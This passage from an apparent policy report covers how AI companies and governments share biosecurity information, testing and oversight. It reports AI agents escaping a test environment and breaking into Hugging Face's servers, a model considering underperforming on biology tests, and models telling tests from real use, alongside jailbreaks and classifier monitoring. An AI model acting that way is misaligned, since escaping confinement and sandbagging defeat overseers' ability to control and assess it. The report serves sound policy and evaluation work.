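Hersman suggests mixing the companies' anonymised data inside a shared body, so that they never see each other's data. Companies can also ask the Justice Department in advance whether it would challenge a plan. To agree on limits, they might use a provision of the Defense Production Act that gives firms a defence against antitrust claims when they act under a government-approved voluntary agreement. FEMA used it in 2020 to coordinate supplies of masks and other medical equipment.

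Once a federal agency has a document, anyone may request it under the Freedom of Information Act. Agencies can withhold classified files and confidential business information, but a university's note on why a virus is hard to grow may be neither. Marking the note as controlled unclassified information does not by itself exempt it. State public-records laws can also cover the emails of virologists at state universities. The surest remedy is a statute that specifically exempts the information. In the meantime, officials can read a sensitive document at a company's office and leave without a copy.

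Trade secrets are easier to deal with. A company keeps its legal rights over a secret, such as the design of its biological filter, as long as it takes reasonable steps to protect the secret, and a federal official who leaks one commits a crime. The greater risk to the company is that a rival hears about the design in a meeting. Ordinary non-disclosure agreements address that risk fairly well, and Hersman wants them in place before any shared body opens.

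Users' conversations are harder to share. The Stored Communications Act of 1986 bars many online services from handing over the contents of customers' messages without consent or a legal order, though it is unclear how far this covers chatbots. A provider may tell the government about an emergency if it believes in good faith that someone could die or suffer serious injury. The case of the customer with the failing cell culture hardly qualifies, since nobody yet knows whether he is dangerous. The company could describe his questions without naming him and leave investigators to seek a warrant, but competent questions about cell culture may not persuade a judge to grant one. European users have further rights under data protection law.

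A company's warning to the government can also be used against it in court. If a company tells an agency in March that its model gives dangerous advice, and someone uses that advice in an attack in June, the victims' lawyers will ask for the March report. A customer might also sue if the company wrongly reported him as a suspected terrorist. In 2024, DHS suggested a safe harbour for such reports, but Congress does not appear to have created one for biology.

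### The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015

People who want a legal safe harbour for sharing information about AI and biology usually start from the one computer security has had for a decade, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. It addresses most of the concerns lawyers have about sharing. If a company follows the act's rules when it shares signs of an attack, nobody can sue it for sharing them. Competitors may exchange them without breaking antitrust law. Agencies must withhold them from freedom-of-information requests, the company keeps its trade secrets, and regulators may not use them to take action against its lawful activities. Sharing is voluntary, but a company that shares must first remove personal details that it knows are not directly related to the threat.

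All this depends on the act's definition of a cybersecurity threat, which is roughly an action on or through a computer system that may lead to an unauthorised attempt to harm the system or the data on it. The definition leaves out actions that only break a consumer service's terms of use. Applied to AI and biology, it gives uneven results:

| Information | Does the 2015 act cover it? |
|---|---|
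| Someone is trying to steal a model's weights | Yes |
| A jailbreak defeats a biological filter | Arguably, if the filter counts as a security control |
| A customer asks suspicious questions about a cell culture | Probably not, since at most he has broken the terms of use |
| A test finds that a model is good at virology | No |
| A DNA firm has doubts about an order | No |

Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that share intelligence about hackers, thinks the act's current definitions could cover much of what AI requires. But he told Roll Call (*Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*, 2026) that the act would benefit from new ones, such as a definition of distillation attacks, in which a rival copies a model by training on its answers. He was discussing the security of AI systems. When a chatbot answers a question about virology, no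 computer is under attack, so even a generous reading of the current definitions probably wouldn't cover it.

The act lets officials who receive information under it use that information to respond to a specific threat of death or serious harm, including the use of a weapon of mass destruction. An investigator who found a plot in a file about hacking could therefore act on it, but the act would not protect a company for reporting the same plot if the company found it in its chat logs. Companies also generally have to send their information to the government through DHS's system to be protected from lawsuits, so a company that went straight to CAISI might not be protected.

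Congress could write a similar law for biology by redefining the information covered and adding CAISI as a recipient. The new law should copy the original law's protections more closely than its method of distribution, which would share transcripts about a virus far too widely.

As of early December 2026, the act is in force, but only until 11 December. It first expired on 30 September 2025. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) warned at the time that losing the act's protections might discourage companies from sharing information with each other as well as with the government. The Congressional Research Service records an extension to 30 January 2026, after which the act lapsed again. President Trump signed a retroactive renewal on 3 February, according to Wiley Connect's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September*. A stopgap spending bill then moved the expiry to December (DiMolfetta,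 2026, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*).

Senator Rand Paul, who also held up the CWMD Office's renewal, is the obstacle to a long extension. He wants any such extension to include limits on officials' contacts with social media companies. *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* (Starks, 2026) reports that 35 business groups asked Congress in November for a ten-year renewal in the annual defence bill. The House version contains one, but the Senate version does not. Paul will lose his committee chair in January because Democrats won the Senate. Maggie Hassan, the committee's second most senior Democrat, has co-sponsored a ten-year extension.

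CNAS's *America's AI Cyber Defense Gap Needs Congress to Act* (2026) argues that these repeated lapses undermine the certainty that companies and agencies need. Daniel has seen little change among organisations that already share, but thinks the uncertainty may have put off newcomers. That is a bad sign for biology, where nearly every participant would be a newcomer. Any version for biology should be permanent or last many years, because a company's lawyer won't rely on a promise that may lapse before its next model comes out.

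### A firewall against regulators and police

The firewall Hersman proposes for her fusion centre would go further than the 2015 act, because it would stop police as well as regulators from using shared data to punish anyone. She writes that trust between companies and government was low after the June dispute over Anthropic's models.

For comparison, Australian law allows the government to use what industry shares only for security purposes, according to Stephanie Crowe, who heads the Australian Cyber Security Centre. She was speaking at a conference covered in GovCIO Media & Research's *Public-Private Threat Sharing Could Give Defenders an Edge*. Her agency has also worked on telling companies what became of their information, because people who report things to government often hear nothing back.

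A firewall can also protect people who deserve punishment. For example, a company could learn in March that its model gives dangerous help, release it anyway in April and hand its test results to the shared body in May. If the firewall covers everything the body holds, sharing the results would keep them from prosecutors, and companies would have the strongest incentive to share when they had done something wrong.

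Lawmakers can prevent the worst of this by protecting the report but not the facts in it. A prosecutor couldn't take the test results from the shared body, but could still demand the company's own copy. The company could fairly object that the prosecutor would never have known to ask without its report, and lawmakers would have to choose between encouraging reports and punishing what they reveal.

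NASA's aviation reporting system offers a model for limiting the protection given to those who report. A pilot who promptly reports a violation can usually escape the penalty, unless the violation was deliberate or involved a crime or an accident. An AI company could have similar protection if it reported a problem soon after discovering it and had not knowingly concealed it. The protection would not cover a customer whom the company reported. Protection with these exceptions would attract fewer reports than complete protection, but it would be much easier to defend after an attack.

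### Who can get a clearance

Even with legal protection, an engineer at an AI company needs a security clearance to read secret files, and she can't apply for one on her own. A government agency, or a contractor already approved for secret work, has to sponsor her and explain why she needs access. She fills in a long questionnaire about her homes, foreign relatives, debts and drug use, and investigators check her answers and talk to people who know her. Cannabis use can count against her even if she bought the drug legally in California. The process often takes months.

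The company usually also needs approval before it can hold classified material. Officials vet its senior managers and check who owns it. A firm with large foreign investors may have to keep those investors away from classified work.

American security clearances require citizenship, with rare exceptions, but export law also accepts permanent residents, so an employee may pass one test and fail the other. Suppose a company's best virologist is an Indian citizen with a green card. She can read the export-controlled transcripts but not the classified file on the militants. Her American manager, who has a clearance, reads the file and asks her to tighten the filter around one kind of question. He isn't allowed to tell her why, though she may be able to infer the reason from the request. If she guesses correctly and asks him to confirm it, he has to end the conversation.

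A company that kept all foreigners off its biosecurity teams would lose expertise and might break the law. US employers may not discriminate by citizenship against permanent residents and some others unless a law or government contract requires it. In 2023 General Motors paid $365,000 to settle Justice Department claims that its export-control checks had treated non-citizens unfairly. Britain has more flexibility because it can give security clearance to some foreigners who have lived there for several years, although it reserves certain posts for its own citizens.

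### Briefings, secure rooms and secondments

An agency can also clear someone for a single briefing. In 2013 the FBI gave scores of bank executives temporary clearances so that it could brief them on attacks against their websites. The listener signs a nondisclosure agreement, leaves her phone outside, hears about one subject and takes no notes away. This is much faster than a full clearance, but she may find it hard to justify her later decisions without revealing what she heard. A single briefing works best for someone who can act alone, such as a head of safeguards who can order a new filter without giving her staff a reason.

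Few AI companies have an approved room for secret discussions, but their staff could borrow one at an FBI office or a national laboratory. Classified computers are harder to borrow. If officials run a copy of a model on one and ask it about a real weapons programme, the record of the session is classified, so the engineers who built the model may never see how it failed. Hersman also wants experts to check whether an adversary could manipulate the models and filters that her proposed centre relies on.

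Secondments place people temporarily in another organisation. A biologist who spends six months inside an agency learns what its warnings mean and whom to call about them. Hersman lists several American templates, including the National Guard and Reserve, the US Digital Service and staff exchanges between intelligence agencies. Federal agencies can borrow university scientists fairly easily because a 1970 law lets them exchange staff with universities and many non-profits, but the law does not cover ordinary companies.

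A company engineer could join the government as a "special government employee", working up to 130 days a year. Federal conflict-of-interest law would bar her from taking part in decisions that affected her employer or her shares in it, unless she had a waiver. For most AI engineers, that would rule out much of the work they are best qualified to do. Agencies could ask these engineers to explain how models behave and leave judgements about particular companies to others.

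### Staff who talk to outside evaluators

Company employees can get into trouble for sharing information even when no government secret is involved. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. OpenAI asked METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August. About a month later OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been METR's technical contact, and Balesni had also worked on the investigation.

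OpenAI says the three researchers broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. It told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct, and it did not link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face incident (Forlini, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026). The company said in a statement that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). It has not published the details.

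The researchers give a different account. Korbak said OpenAI had told him, verbally and not in writing, that the reason was how he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang said the company's stated reason was her access to an executive's email. Korbak, Wang and Balesni write in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, that she had received this access for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove it, but it did not. When she accidentally opened a sensitive message, she reported it within minutes.

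Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models' reasoning open to monitoring. The letter says he consulted his managers throughout and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them. He believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests. All three deny leaking to the press.

Outsiders can't tell who is right, because OpenAI has given no specifics and the researchers say it gave them few. Both accounts could be partly true, since someone can share information in good faith and still break a rule. Korbak and colleagues also say that OpenAI was developing its policies for the METR investigation "in real time". If so, employees had to guess what they could tell an evaluator while the rules were changing. The researchers ask the company to set out clearly how staff may work with outside safety organisations.

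The same uncertainty would hamper work on biology. A company virologist who takes a call from a government tester about a worrying transcript needs to know whether she can answer. Her employer could give her a list of approved contacts and subjects, and name someone who must answer questions about anything else within a day. It could also promise to respond to a promptly admitted honest mistake with training rather than dismissal, while remaining free to punish deliberate leaks. California's 2025 law on frontier AI protects certain safety employees who take serious concerns to federal authorities, the state's attorney general or their own managers, but it does not give the same protection to those who take them to a non-profit such as METR.

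OpenAI has since written some rules for outside assessors as part of a pilot, announced on 16 November, with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out protocols for discussions with employees, secure work on site, conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week stay to review OpenAI's tests for behaviour such as deception. Apollo will have six people there for four months. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats Apollo's right to explain publicly the limits on its access as essential to the arrangement. None of this work is about biology, but a visiting virologist would need much the same terms.

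The access is narrower than OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September, when he spoke of treating outside evaluators like employees. MPR News' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) calls the pilot much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of partners but agrees that the pilot falls short of the pledge. Other companies should soon have more outsiders too. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, reported on 6 December that the leading laboratories had agreed to hire external safety auditors by the end of the month. Laboratory staff will need to know by then what they may tell the auditors.

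### Britain and other allies

Sharing with another government adds a second set of laws and secrets. The easiest partner for the United States is Britain, whose AI Security Institute has worked with CAISI and its predecessor since the two governments signed a memorandum of understanding in April 2024. The memorandum provided for joint model tests and staff exchanges. It is not a treaty and does not replace an export licence, a clearance or a company's consent, so Britain could not use it to demand access when Anthropic withheld its model in September.

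The wider network of AI safety institutes grew out of a summit in Seoul in 2024 and includes Japan, Kenya, Singapore and the European Union. Its members can agree on how to run a fair uplift study and can compare results from studies that use harmless substitutes, such as the yeast study. They have no common system of clearances, so a secret finding could reach all of them only in reworded form.

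The Five Eyes alliance of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, Britain and the United States has the opposite strengths. Its intelligence services have exchanged secrets for decades and have the clearances, secure rooms and communications to do it. An American analyst can mark the file on the militants for release to all five countries. But recipients need permission to pass it on, so a British official who wanted to warn a French vaccine maker would have to ask Washington first. The alliance's regular contacts are also mostly between spies and soldiers, who may not know which biologist to ask.

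Hersman proposes adding the other Five Eyes members to the link between CAISI and the British institute later, if they can manage the export controls. She points out that the United States and Britain know far more about these threats than most other governments, and that limited foreign access to the strongest models will widen the gap. A country outside this arrangement may therefore have an outbreak without knowing what the Americans and British suspected. The two governments could reduce that risk by agreeing in advance what they would tell any country in an emergency, whatever its clearances.

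### The narrower scope for exchange with China

China has some of the expertise and many of the models, but the United States has to assume that anything it shares with China could reach Chinese military researchers. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors who could reassure either country about the other's laboratories.

Refusing to talk has risks too. In the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Trump-Xi Summit*, Nathan Paxton argues that governments tend to assume the worst about a rival and that suspicion in one field spreads to others. If American leaders describe AI as possibly world-ending and also try to keep China from its benefits, Chinese leaders may wonder whether the United States has changed its position on biological weapons. They might then expand their own research, which they would see as defensive but which could alarm Washington.

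Goldsmith, in *Establishing US-China cooperation on open-source AI-biosecurity risks*, sees an opportunity for the two countries to cooperate on models that anyone can download. No government controls these models once they are released, and a terrorist could use them against either country. He wants the United States to build a system for detecting dangerous collaboration on such models and to remain willing to exchange some of the resulting intelligence with China. He also recommends seeking common standards for screening the private development of harmful biological agents, and including China in good faith.

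Shared standards are more promising than shared intelligence. Chinese and American DNA suppliers could agree to check who their customers are without disclosing which sequences their screening flags. Intelligence is harder to exchange, because even a warning about one downloadable model may reveal how the sender was monitoring it. The two governments could still warn each other that a particular model lacks safeguards, or that a group is trying to buy a listed pathogen, if they first removed anything about how they knew. American officials should send only what they would be content for a hostile weapons programme to read. That excludes transcripts, working methods and the reasons past programmes failed, but it allows a telephone line staffed around the clock in each capital.

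## Testing models against sensitive threat knowledge

An analyst who can't show an AI company her file on the militants can still use it to write test questions about the kind of problem that stopped them. She can try the questions on the company's model and tell the company how useful the answers were. The company then learns whether its model would have helped the militants, but not who they were. Joint evaluations like this are probably the most practical way to apply secret knowledge about weapons to AI safety work, although a lot can go wrong between writing a question and reporting the result.

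### How a joint evaluation runs

Neither CAISI nor Britain's AI Security Institute appears to have published a full protocol for its biological tests, but their agreements and the companies' accounts of testing show the main steps. Suppose a company is about to release a model. CAISI and the analyst's agency, along with an Energy Department laboratory, want to know whether the model would help someone whose experiment has stalled.

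The company's safety staff and lawyers first agree with CAISI on which version of the model the testers will get, for how long, and who may read the results. The company learns only that the test concerns biology, because a more precise description would reveal part of the file. One risk is that the testers examine a different version from the one the public later gets. This happens even in companies' own tests. Anthropic did its expert red-teaming of Mythos 5, its strongest model of June 2026, on an earlier version than the final one. It expected the two to be about equally capable but did not compare them directly. A short retest of the final version would show whether the earlier results still apply.

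The company then gives the testers a model with its safeguards reduced or removed. With the safeguards on, they would mostly see refusals, which reveal little about what the model could do for someone who found a jailbreak. The testers' accounts become a target for theft because they give access to abilities that ordinary customers don't see. Even without safeguards, a model may not cooperate fully. Anthropic noticed that its version of Mythos 5 sometimes considered refusing or underperforming on dual-use and harmful biology tasks, though it thought the effect too small to change its conclusions. Bengio and colleagues warn that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so testers could miss a dangerous ability. The testers may also use the model poorly. Anthropic has found that getting the best scientific work out of a model takes expertise in both the science and language models,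 and a weapons specialist with a clearance may never have used this one.

The analyst and the laboratory's biologists write the questions, and only they and a few cleared colleagues know why each one is there. Suppose they write 60, of which 20 concern the militants' stalled experiments. The other 40 are there partly to hide those 20, because if all 60 concerned stalled experiments, anyone who saw the list could guess where the militants got stuck. The analyst may still choose badly, by testing for a problem that stopped one group three years ago and missing the one the next group will face. Somebody should also try the questions using only the internet, since some answers may be easy to find there.

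If the test runs on the company's servers, the company could record the questions. Running it on the government's secure computers protects the questions, but the company then has to hand over a copy of the model's weights, which are among its most valuable assets. Engineers hope to avoid this choice with *secure enclaves*, sealed-off areas of a chip whose contents even the machine's owner can't read.

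OpenMined's *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* describes a small trial of the idea. The British institute hosted a biology data set, Anthropic supplied an open-source model as a stand-in for its own, and the software kept the data private from Anthropic and the model private from the institute. OpenMined, the non-profit that makes the software, believes this was the first practical test of secure enclaves for AI evaluation between two organisations. CAISI has also signed a research agreement with OpenMined, according to NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations*. But the trial did not use a frontier model or secret questions, so an agency with an informant to protect will want more evidence.

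Biologists, who don't need to see the file, then grade the answers, ideally without knowing which model wrote them. Suppose the model refuses 12 of the 60 questions and gives useful answers to 36. It scores 60 per cent if refusals count as failures, and 75 per cent if the graders leave them out. If everyone had agreed that 70 per cent was worrying, only the second score would raise concern, so they need to choose how to count refusals before the test. Graders will also disagree about whether some advice would work, and they can't lawfully test the most dangerous answers to find out.

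Finally, the testers write up the result in several versions:

| Version | What it contains | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Government (classified) | Every question, answer and score, with the reason for each question | The company's user data and trade secrets |
| Company (restricted) | The total score, the kinds of question the model answered best, sample answers to the safer ones | The file, and the questions drawn from it |
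| Public | The version tested, the number of questions, who graded them, how people did without the model, what the company changed | Questions, answers and specific weak points |

The company's version may not have enough detail to act on. If engineers learn from it that the model is good at rescuing stalled experiments, they know which filter to improve. But they have never seen the 20 questions, so they can't tell whether the new filter catches them, and the testers have to run the questions again. The parties may also disagree about how much the company must do in response to a bad score, and testing can't settle that.

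### CAISI and its British counterpart

In May 2026, CAISI announced agreements with three American developers, bringing its total to five. The total includes the 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, which Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) confirmed were still running on updated terms. All five agreements allow tests before and after a model's release. CAISI hasn't disclosed how many of its more than 40 evaluations covered biology.

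It gets much of its specialist help through the TRAINS Taskforce, which had participants from more than ten agencies by May. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists chemical and biological security among the taskforce's subjects. Members share staff and equipment, design new tests together and run joint red-teaming exercises. Ten of the Energy Department's national laboratories have taken part from the start.

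It is less clear how much of this testing is classified. CAISI's parent agency, NIST, wrote in May that the agreements "support testing in classified environments". Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* went further, reporting that the models would undergo such tests. But CAISI's description of its duties, in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, gives it the lead only in "unclassified evaluations" of risks such as biosecurity and chemical weapons. Presumably another agency leads the classified ones, but the public documents don't name one for biology.

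The long title of that page is CAISI's new name, which since autumn 2026 has included "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term for AI. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported in November that the center had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its research. One director had lasted only days in April, and his successor resigned after a few months. Two former officials told the Associated Press that staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Some think this could bring the center more influence and money, while critics fear that officials might soften its findings to please the industry.

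CAISI gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart receives. The British institute has also published more about its results, including a December 2025 report on trends across more than 30 models it had tested. The institute's weakness is access, as Anthropic's refusal in September showed.

The two institutes sometimes work together. In November 2024 they published the results of a joint test of an Anthropic model's abilities, including in biology, and NIST lists another joint exercise among its news for 2026. They complement each other well in biology, since the United States has the national laboratories and the British institute has more money.

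### What system cards disclose

When a company releases a model, it usually publishes a system card, a report on the model's abilities and safety tests. System cards from 2026 cover the companies' own biological tests in great detail but include very little about the government's tests.

In the chapter on chemical and biological risks in its Mythos 5 card, Anthropic says that the consultancy Deloitte supplied red-teamers and that SecureBio, Signature Science and Dyno Therapeutics helped build tests. The chapter doesn't mention a government test. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 card has headings for the British institute's work on alignment (whether the model behaves as its makers intend) and on how well people can monitor the model, but these are separate from the pages on biology.

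CAISI had agreements with both companies, so officials may well have tested both models for biological risk. But a reader of the Mythos 5 chapter can't tell whether officials ran no test, tested and found nothing, found a problem that Anthropic fixed, or found one that Anthropic disputed. Some of the missing detail already exists in writing. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations* (2025), which compares companies' reports with a proposed reporting standard called STREAM, notes that several developers share many details of their tests with national institutes.

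Private testers have shown that they can publish more without disclosing much sensitive information. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* found that, without the safeguards OpenAI adds to its online service, the model occasionally gave potentially hazardous information. After a limited release, SecureBio also tested the model's safeguards. The model answered 99 per cent of harmless prompts correctly but refused only 66 per cent of high-risk ones, while the best models refuse more than 90 per cent. Readers can see the gap in the safeguards from these figures without seeing any dangerous prompts. For each government test, a company could add similar information to its card, stating which version the officials tested, whether the safeguards were on and whether the company changed anything afterwards.

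### The nuclear classifier

The fullest public account of a company and a security agency working together while keeping secrets from each other concerns nuclear weapons. In April 2024 Anthropic began working with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the Energy Department agency that maintains the American nuclear stockpile. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) made the work public that November. NNSA staff spent a year red-teaming Claude models in a secure environment. The partners then built a *classifier*, a program that sorts conversations, designed to separate worrying questions about weapons from harmless ones about power stations, medicine or policy.

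NNSA knew which questions suggest that someone is trying to build a weapon, but much of that knowledge is classified, and Anthropic had to keep its users' conversations private, so neither could give the other its real data. NNSA instead drew up a list of warning signs at a level of classification that Anthropic's team could receive, and added some example prompts. Anthropic built the classifier from the list and used the examples to generate artificial conversations to test it on. It sent the results to NNSA, whose experts checked whether the labels were right, and the partners repeated the cycle to make the classifier more precise.

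FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports a test of the classifier on more than 300 artificial prompts. The classifier caught 94.8 per cent of the prompts about weapons, raised no false alarms, and labelled 96.2 per cent of all prompts correctly.

There were no false alarms, so every error was a missed weapons prompt. The errors made up 3.8 per cent of all prompts and 5.2 per cent of weapons prompts, so about 73 per cent of the prompts (3.8 ÷ 5.2) must have been about weapons. In a set of 300, that means about 219 weapons prompts, of which the classifier missed about 11, and only about 81 harmless ones.

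Finding no false alarms in 81 harmless test cases is not enough to show that they are rare. When something never happens in *n* tries, statisticians put the highest plausible rate at about 3 ÷ *n*, which is nearly 4 per cent for 81 tries. Even a much lower rate would cause trouble, because almost all real conversations are harmless. Suppose users have a million conversations about nuclear subjects, and 100 of them are about building a weapon. A classifier that catches 95 of the 100 and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest will produce about 10,000 false alarms, or more than 100 for each weapons conversation it catches.

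When Anthropic tried the classifier on a share of its real traffic, it wrongly flagged some conversations about news from the Middle East that involved nuclear weapons. Another Anthropic tool, which reviews several flagged conversations together, used the extra context to correctly sort these as harmless. The classifier also caught Anthropic's own red-teamers, who didn't know it was running. That is encouraging, but they were using deliberately worrying prompts, and a careful weapons engineer would be harder to spot. Anthropic gave no detection rate for real traffic.

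Anthropic planned to share the approach with the Frontier Model Forum so other companies could copy it. Much of the method would also suit biology. Artificial prompts protect users whatever the subject, and an agency can correct a filter repeatedly without seeing anyone's logs. Reviewing several conversations together would be even more useful in biology, because one question about a failing cell culture reveals almost nothing on its own.

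The list of warning signs would be much harder to write for biology than for nuclear weapons. Nuclear weapons data is secret by law and NNSA has most of it, so the agency can decide with some authority which questions matter. No agency has that authority in biology, where weapon-makers and vaccine researchers ask many of the same questions. The test would need thousands of harmless prompts, including many that experts would argue over. Anthropic's loosening of its biology blocks in August gives some idea of how quickly false alarms accumulate. A biological list might also be more dangerous if it leaked, because its readers wouldn't need anything as hard to get as enriched uranium.

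### What virologists add

Some of the best biological tests use no secret information. SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety, both non-profits, released the Virology Capabilities Test in 2025. They worked with virologists to assemble 322 questions about laboratory problems, and many of the questions include an image. The two groups wanted questions that a person couldn't answer with a quick search. Each question offers several statements, and an answer counts only if it identifies every correct statement and no others.

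For comparison, expert virologists with internet access answered questions from their own specialities and got 22.1 per cent right on average. The marking is harsh, because an answer counts as right only if every statement in the question is judged correctly. If a question has six statements and an expert judges each one correctly 78 per cent of the time, with independent mistakes, she gets all six right only 0.78⁶ of the time, or about 22.5 per cent. OpenAI's o3 model scored 43.8 per cent in the original study and beat 94 per cent of the experts. By June 2026 Anthropic's Mythos 5 was scoring 56 per cent, which by the same arithmetic means judging about 91 per cent of the statements correctly.

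The questions are not online and are shared only with AI developers and selected researchers, partly because a collection of expert troubleshooting could help people seeking to cause harm, and partly because a model trained on the answers would get a meaningless score. Companies can still publish their results for readers to compare. Anthropic's card gives scores of 57 per cent for Mythos Preview, 50 for Opus 4.7 and 47 for Opus 4.8. The virologists' knowledge has therefore reached several companies without anyone needing a security clearance.

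But the number is becoming less useful. Anthropic treats a score as notable if it reaches the experts' average, and all four of these models scored more than twice that. A test that every new model passes can't help a company decide which one needs stronger safeguards. The test also measures only the quality of a model's advice. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) points out that such tests don't measure hands-on skill, or whether a beginner would know what to ask and how to use the reply.

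### Harmless stand-ins for dangerous work

Researchers have to watch beginners work to find out what they can do with a model's advice. Safety concerns and weapons laws rule out working with dangerous pathogens, so researchers use *proxy tasks*, which are harmless tasks that require similar skills.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* reports the largest public trial of this kind, the 153-person study in which AI gave novices no significant advantage. The participants attempted five tasks that stand in for the stages of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The investigators filed their analysis plan before they learned who had access to AI.

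A trial with about 76 people in each group can miss a large effect if few people succeed in either group. Suppose 5 per cent of beginners finish a set of tasks with only the internet, and AI doubles the figure to 10 per cent. About four people would finish in the first group and eight in the second, a difference that chance could easily produce. To detect the effect reliably, researchers would need more than 400 people in each group, and laboratory space for all of them.

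Tasks on a computer are much cheaper to run, and their results have been very different. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) tested beginners on eight sets of problems, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. AI made the beginners about four times as accurate, with a plausible range of 2.63 to 6.87 times. Four of the sets had scores from experts using only the internet, and beginners with AI beat the experts on three of them. The models often scored higher on their own than beginners did with their help, so the beginners evidently weren't getting the best out of them. But answering correctly on a computer doesn't show that someone can grow a healthy cell culture, and the two studies together suggest that AI currently helps beginners more with the thinking than with hands-on lab work.

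Companies also test models on defensive problems instead of offensive ones. For Mythos 5, Anthropic paired six biologists with experts in using language models and gave each pair 16 hours to plan how to protect rice from an imaginary engineered disease. Three of the biologists specialized in plant disease. Two of the three non-specialist pairs scored higher than every specialist pair on both scientific quality and feasibility. Expert graders estimated that the plans would have taken an average of 72.5 working days to produce without AI. This was Anthropic's strongest evidence that the model might substitute for a rare specialist. But there were only six pairs, none of them worked without the model, and nobody tested the plans in a laboratory.

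It is hard to know how far any of these results apply to a weapon, and they could overstate or understate the danger. A harmless organism may be easier to grow than a dangerous one and come with better instructions, so beginners may look more capable than they would be. Volunteers are usually given the materials, whereas an attacker has to obtain them. In another of Anthropic's trials, teams without the relevant expertise felt that the model helped them least with getting materials and producing the agent, stages that a proxy task may skip. But volunteers stop when the study ends, while a determined group can keep trying for years as models improve.

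Threat knowledge could make the proxies better. An analyst who knows where the militants got stuck could suggest a harmless task that is difficult in the same way. Stage six of the yeast study may be such a task. Researchers could use the task she suggested without learning why she chose it, but they couldn't explain in their paper why readers should think it resembles the real one. Reviewers would have to take that on trust.

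NIST is seeking comments until 22 February 2027 on a draft guide, *Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* ("SI" stands for super intelligence). NIST could help by using the final guide to ask researchers to explain how they get from a proxy result to a conclusion about weapons, and to mark any step that relies on evidence they can't disclose.

### Checking a secret test

The main complaint about secret testing in general is that outsiders have to take the results on trust. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that people shouldn't have to accept high-stakes results from AI on "institutional faith" alone, without evidence they can verify. A government test that outsiders can't examine requires the same kind of faith. The testers might have written poor questions or graded the answers carelessly, and an administration might exaggerate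 a danger to punish one company or hide it to help another.

The American programme has become harder to check over the past year. Gizmodo reported in June that CAISI would keep testing models but might not be able to publish its findings, and by August members of Congress were asking why the reports had stopped. Semafor's *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) described fears that secrecy would also discourage companies from joining voluntary reviews, because firms without a briefing on the unpublished framework knew too little about it.

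Companies' own tests are also hard for outsiders to check. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research laboratory Simula, found that outsiders could not reproduce several of the strongest benchmark results, partly because the results depended on Anthropic's internal testing systems. Government testers with full access could be a useful check on such claims, but only if the public hears what they found.

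Agencies have good reasons to keep the test questions secret. If the questions were public, developers could train models on them, deliberately or by accident, and an attacker could use them as a study guide. Answers that work are even more dangerous. Hiding everything else is much harder to justify. An agency can publish how many questions it asked, who wrote and graded them, how people did without the model, and roughly how the model scored. An attacker choosing a model would learn little new from a high score published by CAISI, because Anthropic already announces that it treats its strongest models as possibly able to help with known weapons.

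Outsiders can also get some assurance about the part that stays secret. Cleared biologists from a second laboratory could regrade a sample of the answers without seeing the first marks, and the agency could publish how often the two groups agreed. Before the test, the agency could publish a digital fingerprint of the question file, a short code that changes if anyone alters a word. An inspector could later use this code to confirm that nobody had swapped the questions after seeing the score. Congressional committees with cleared staff could read the full report.

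The British institute could also test the same model with its own secret questions. If the two governments reached the same conclusion using separate questions and intelligence, it would be less likely to result from a mistake by either one. They could announce their agreement without releasing any questions, but CAISI would have to start publishing again.

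## Reporting suspected misuse

Unlike tests, which estimate what a model could do for an attacker, a company's logs record what people have asked the model for. When a conversation looks dangerous, the company has to decide whether to withhold the answer, close the account or tell someone outside the company. US federal law does not appear to require companies to report a user who merely seems suspicious, so each company sets its own threshold for reporting.

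### From flag to referral

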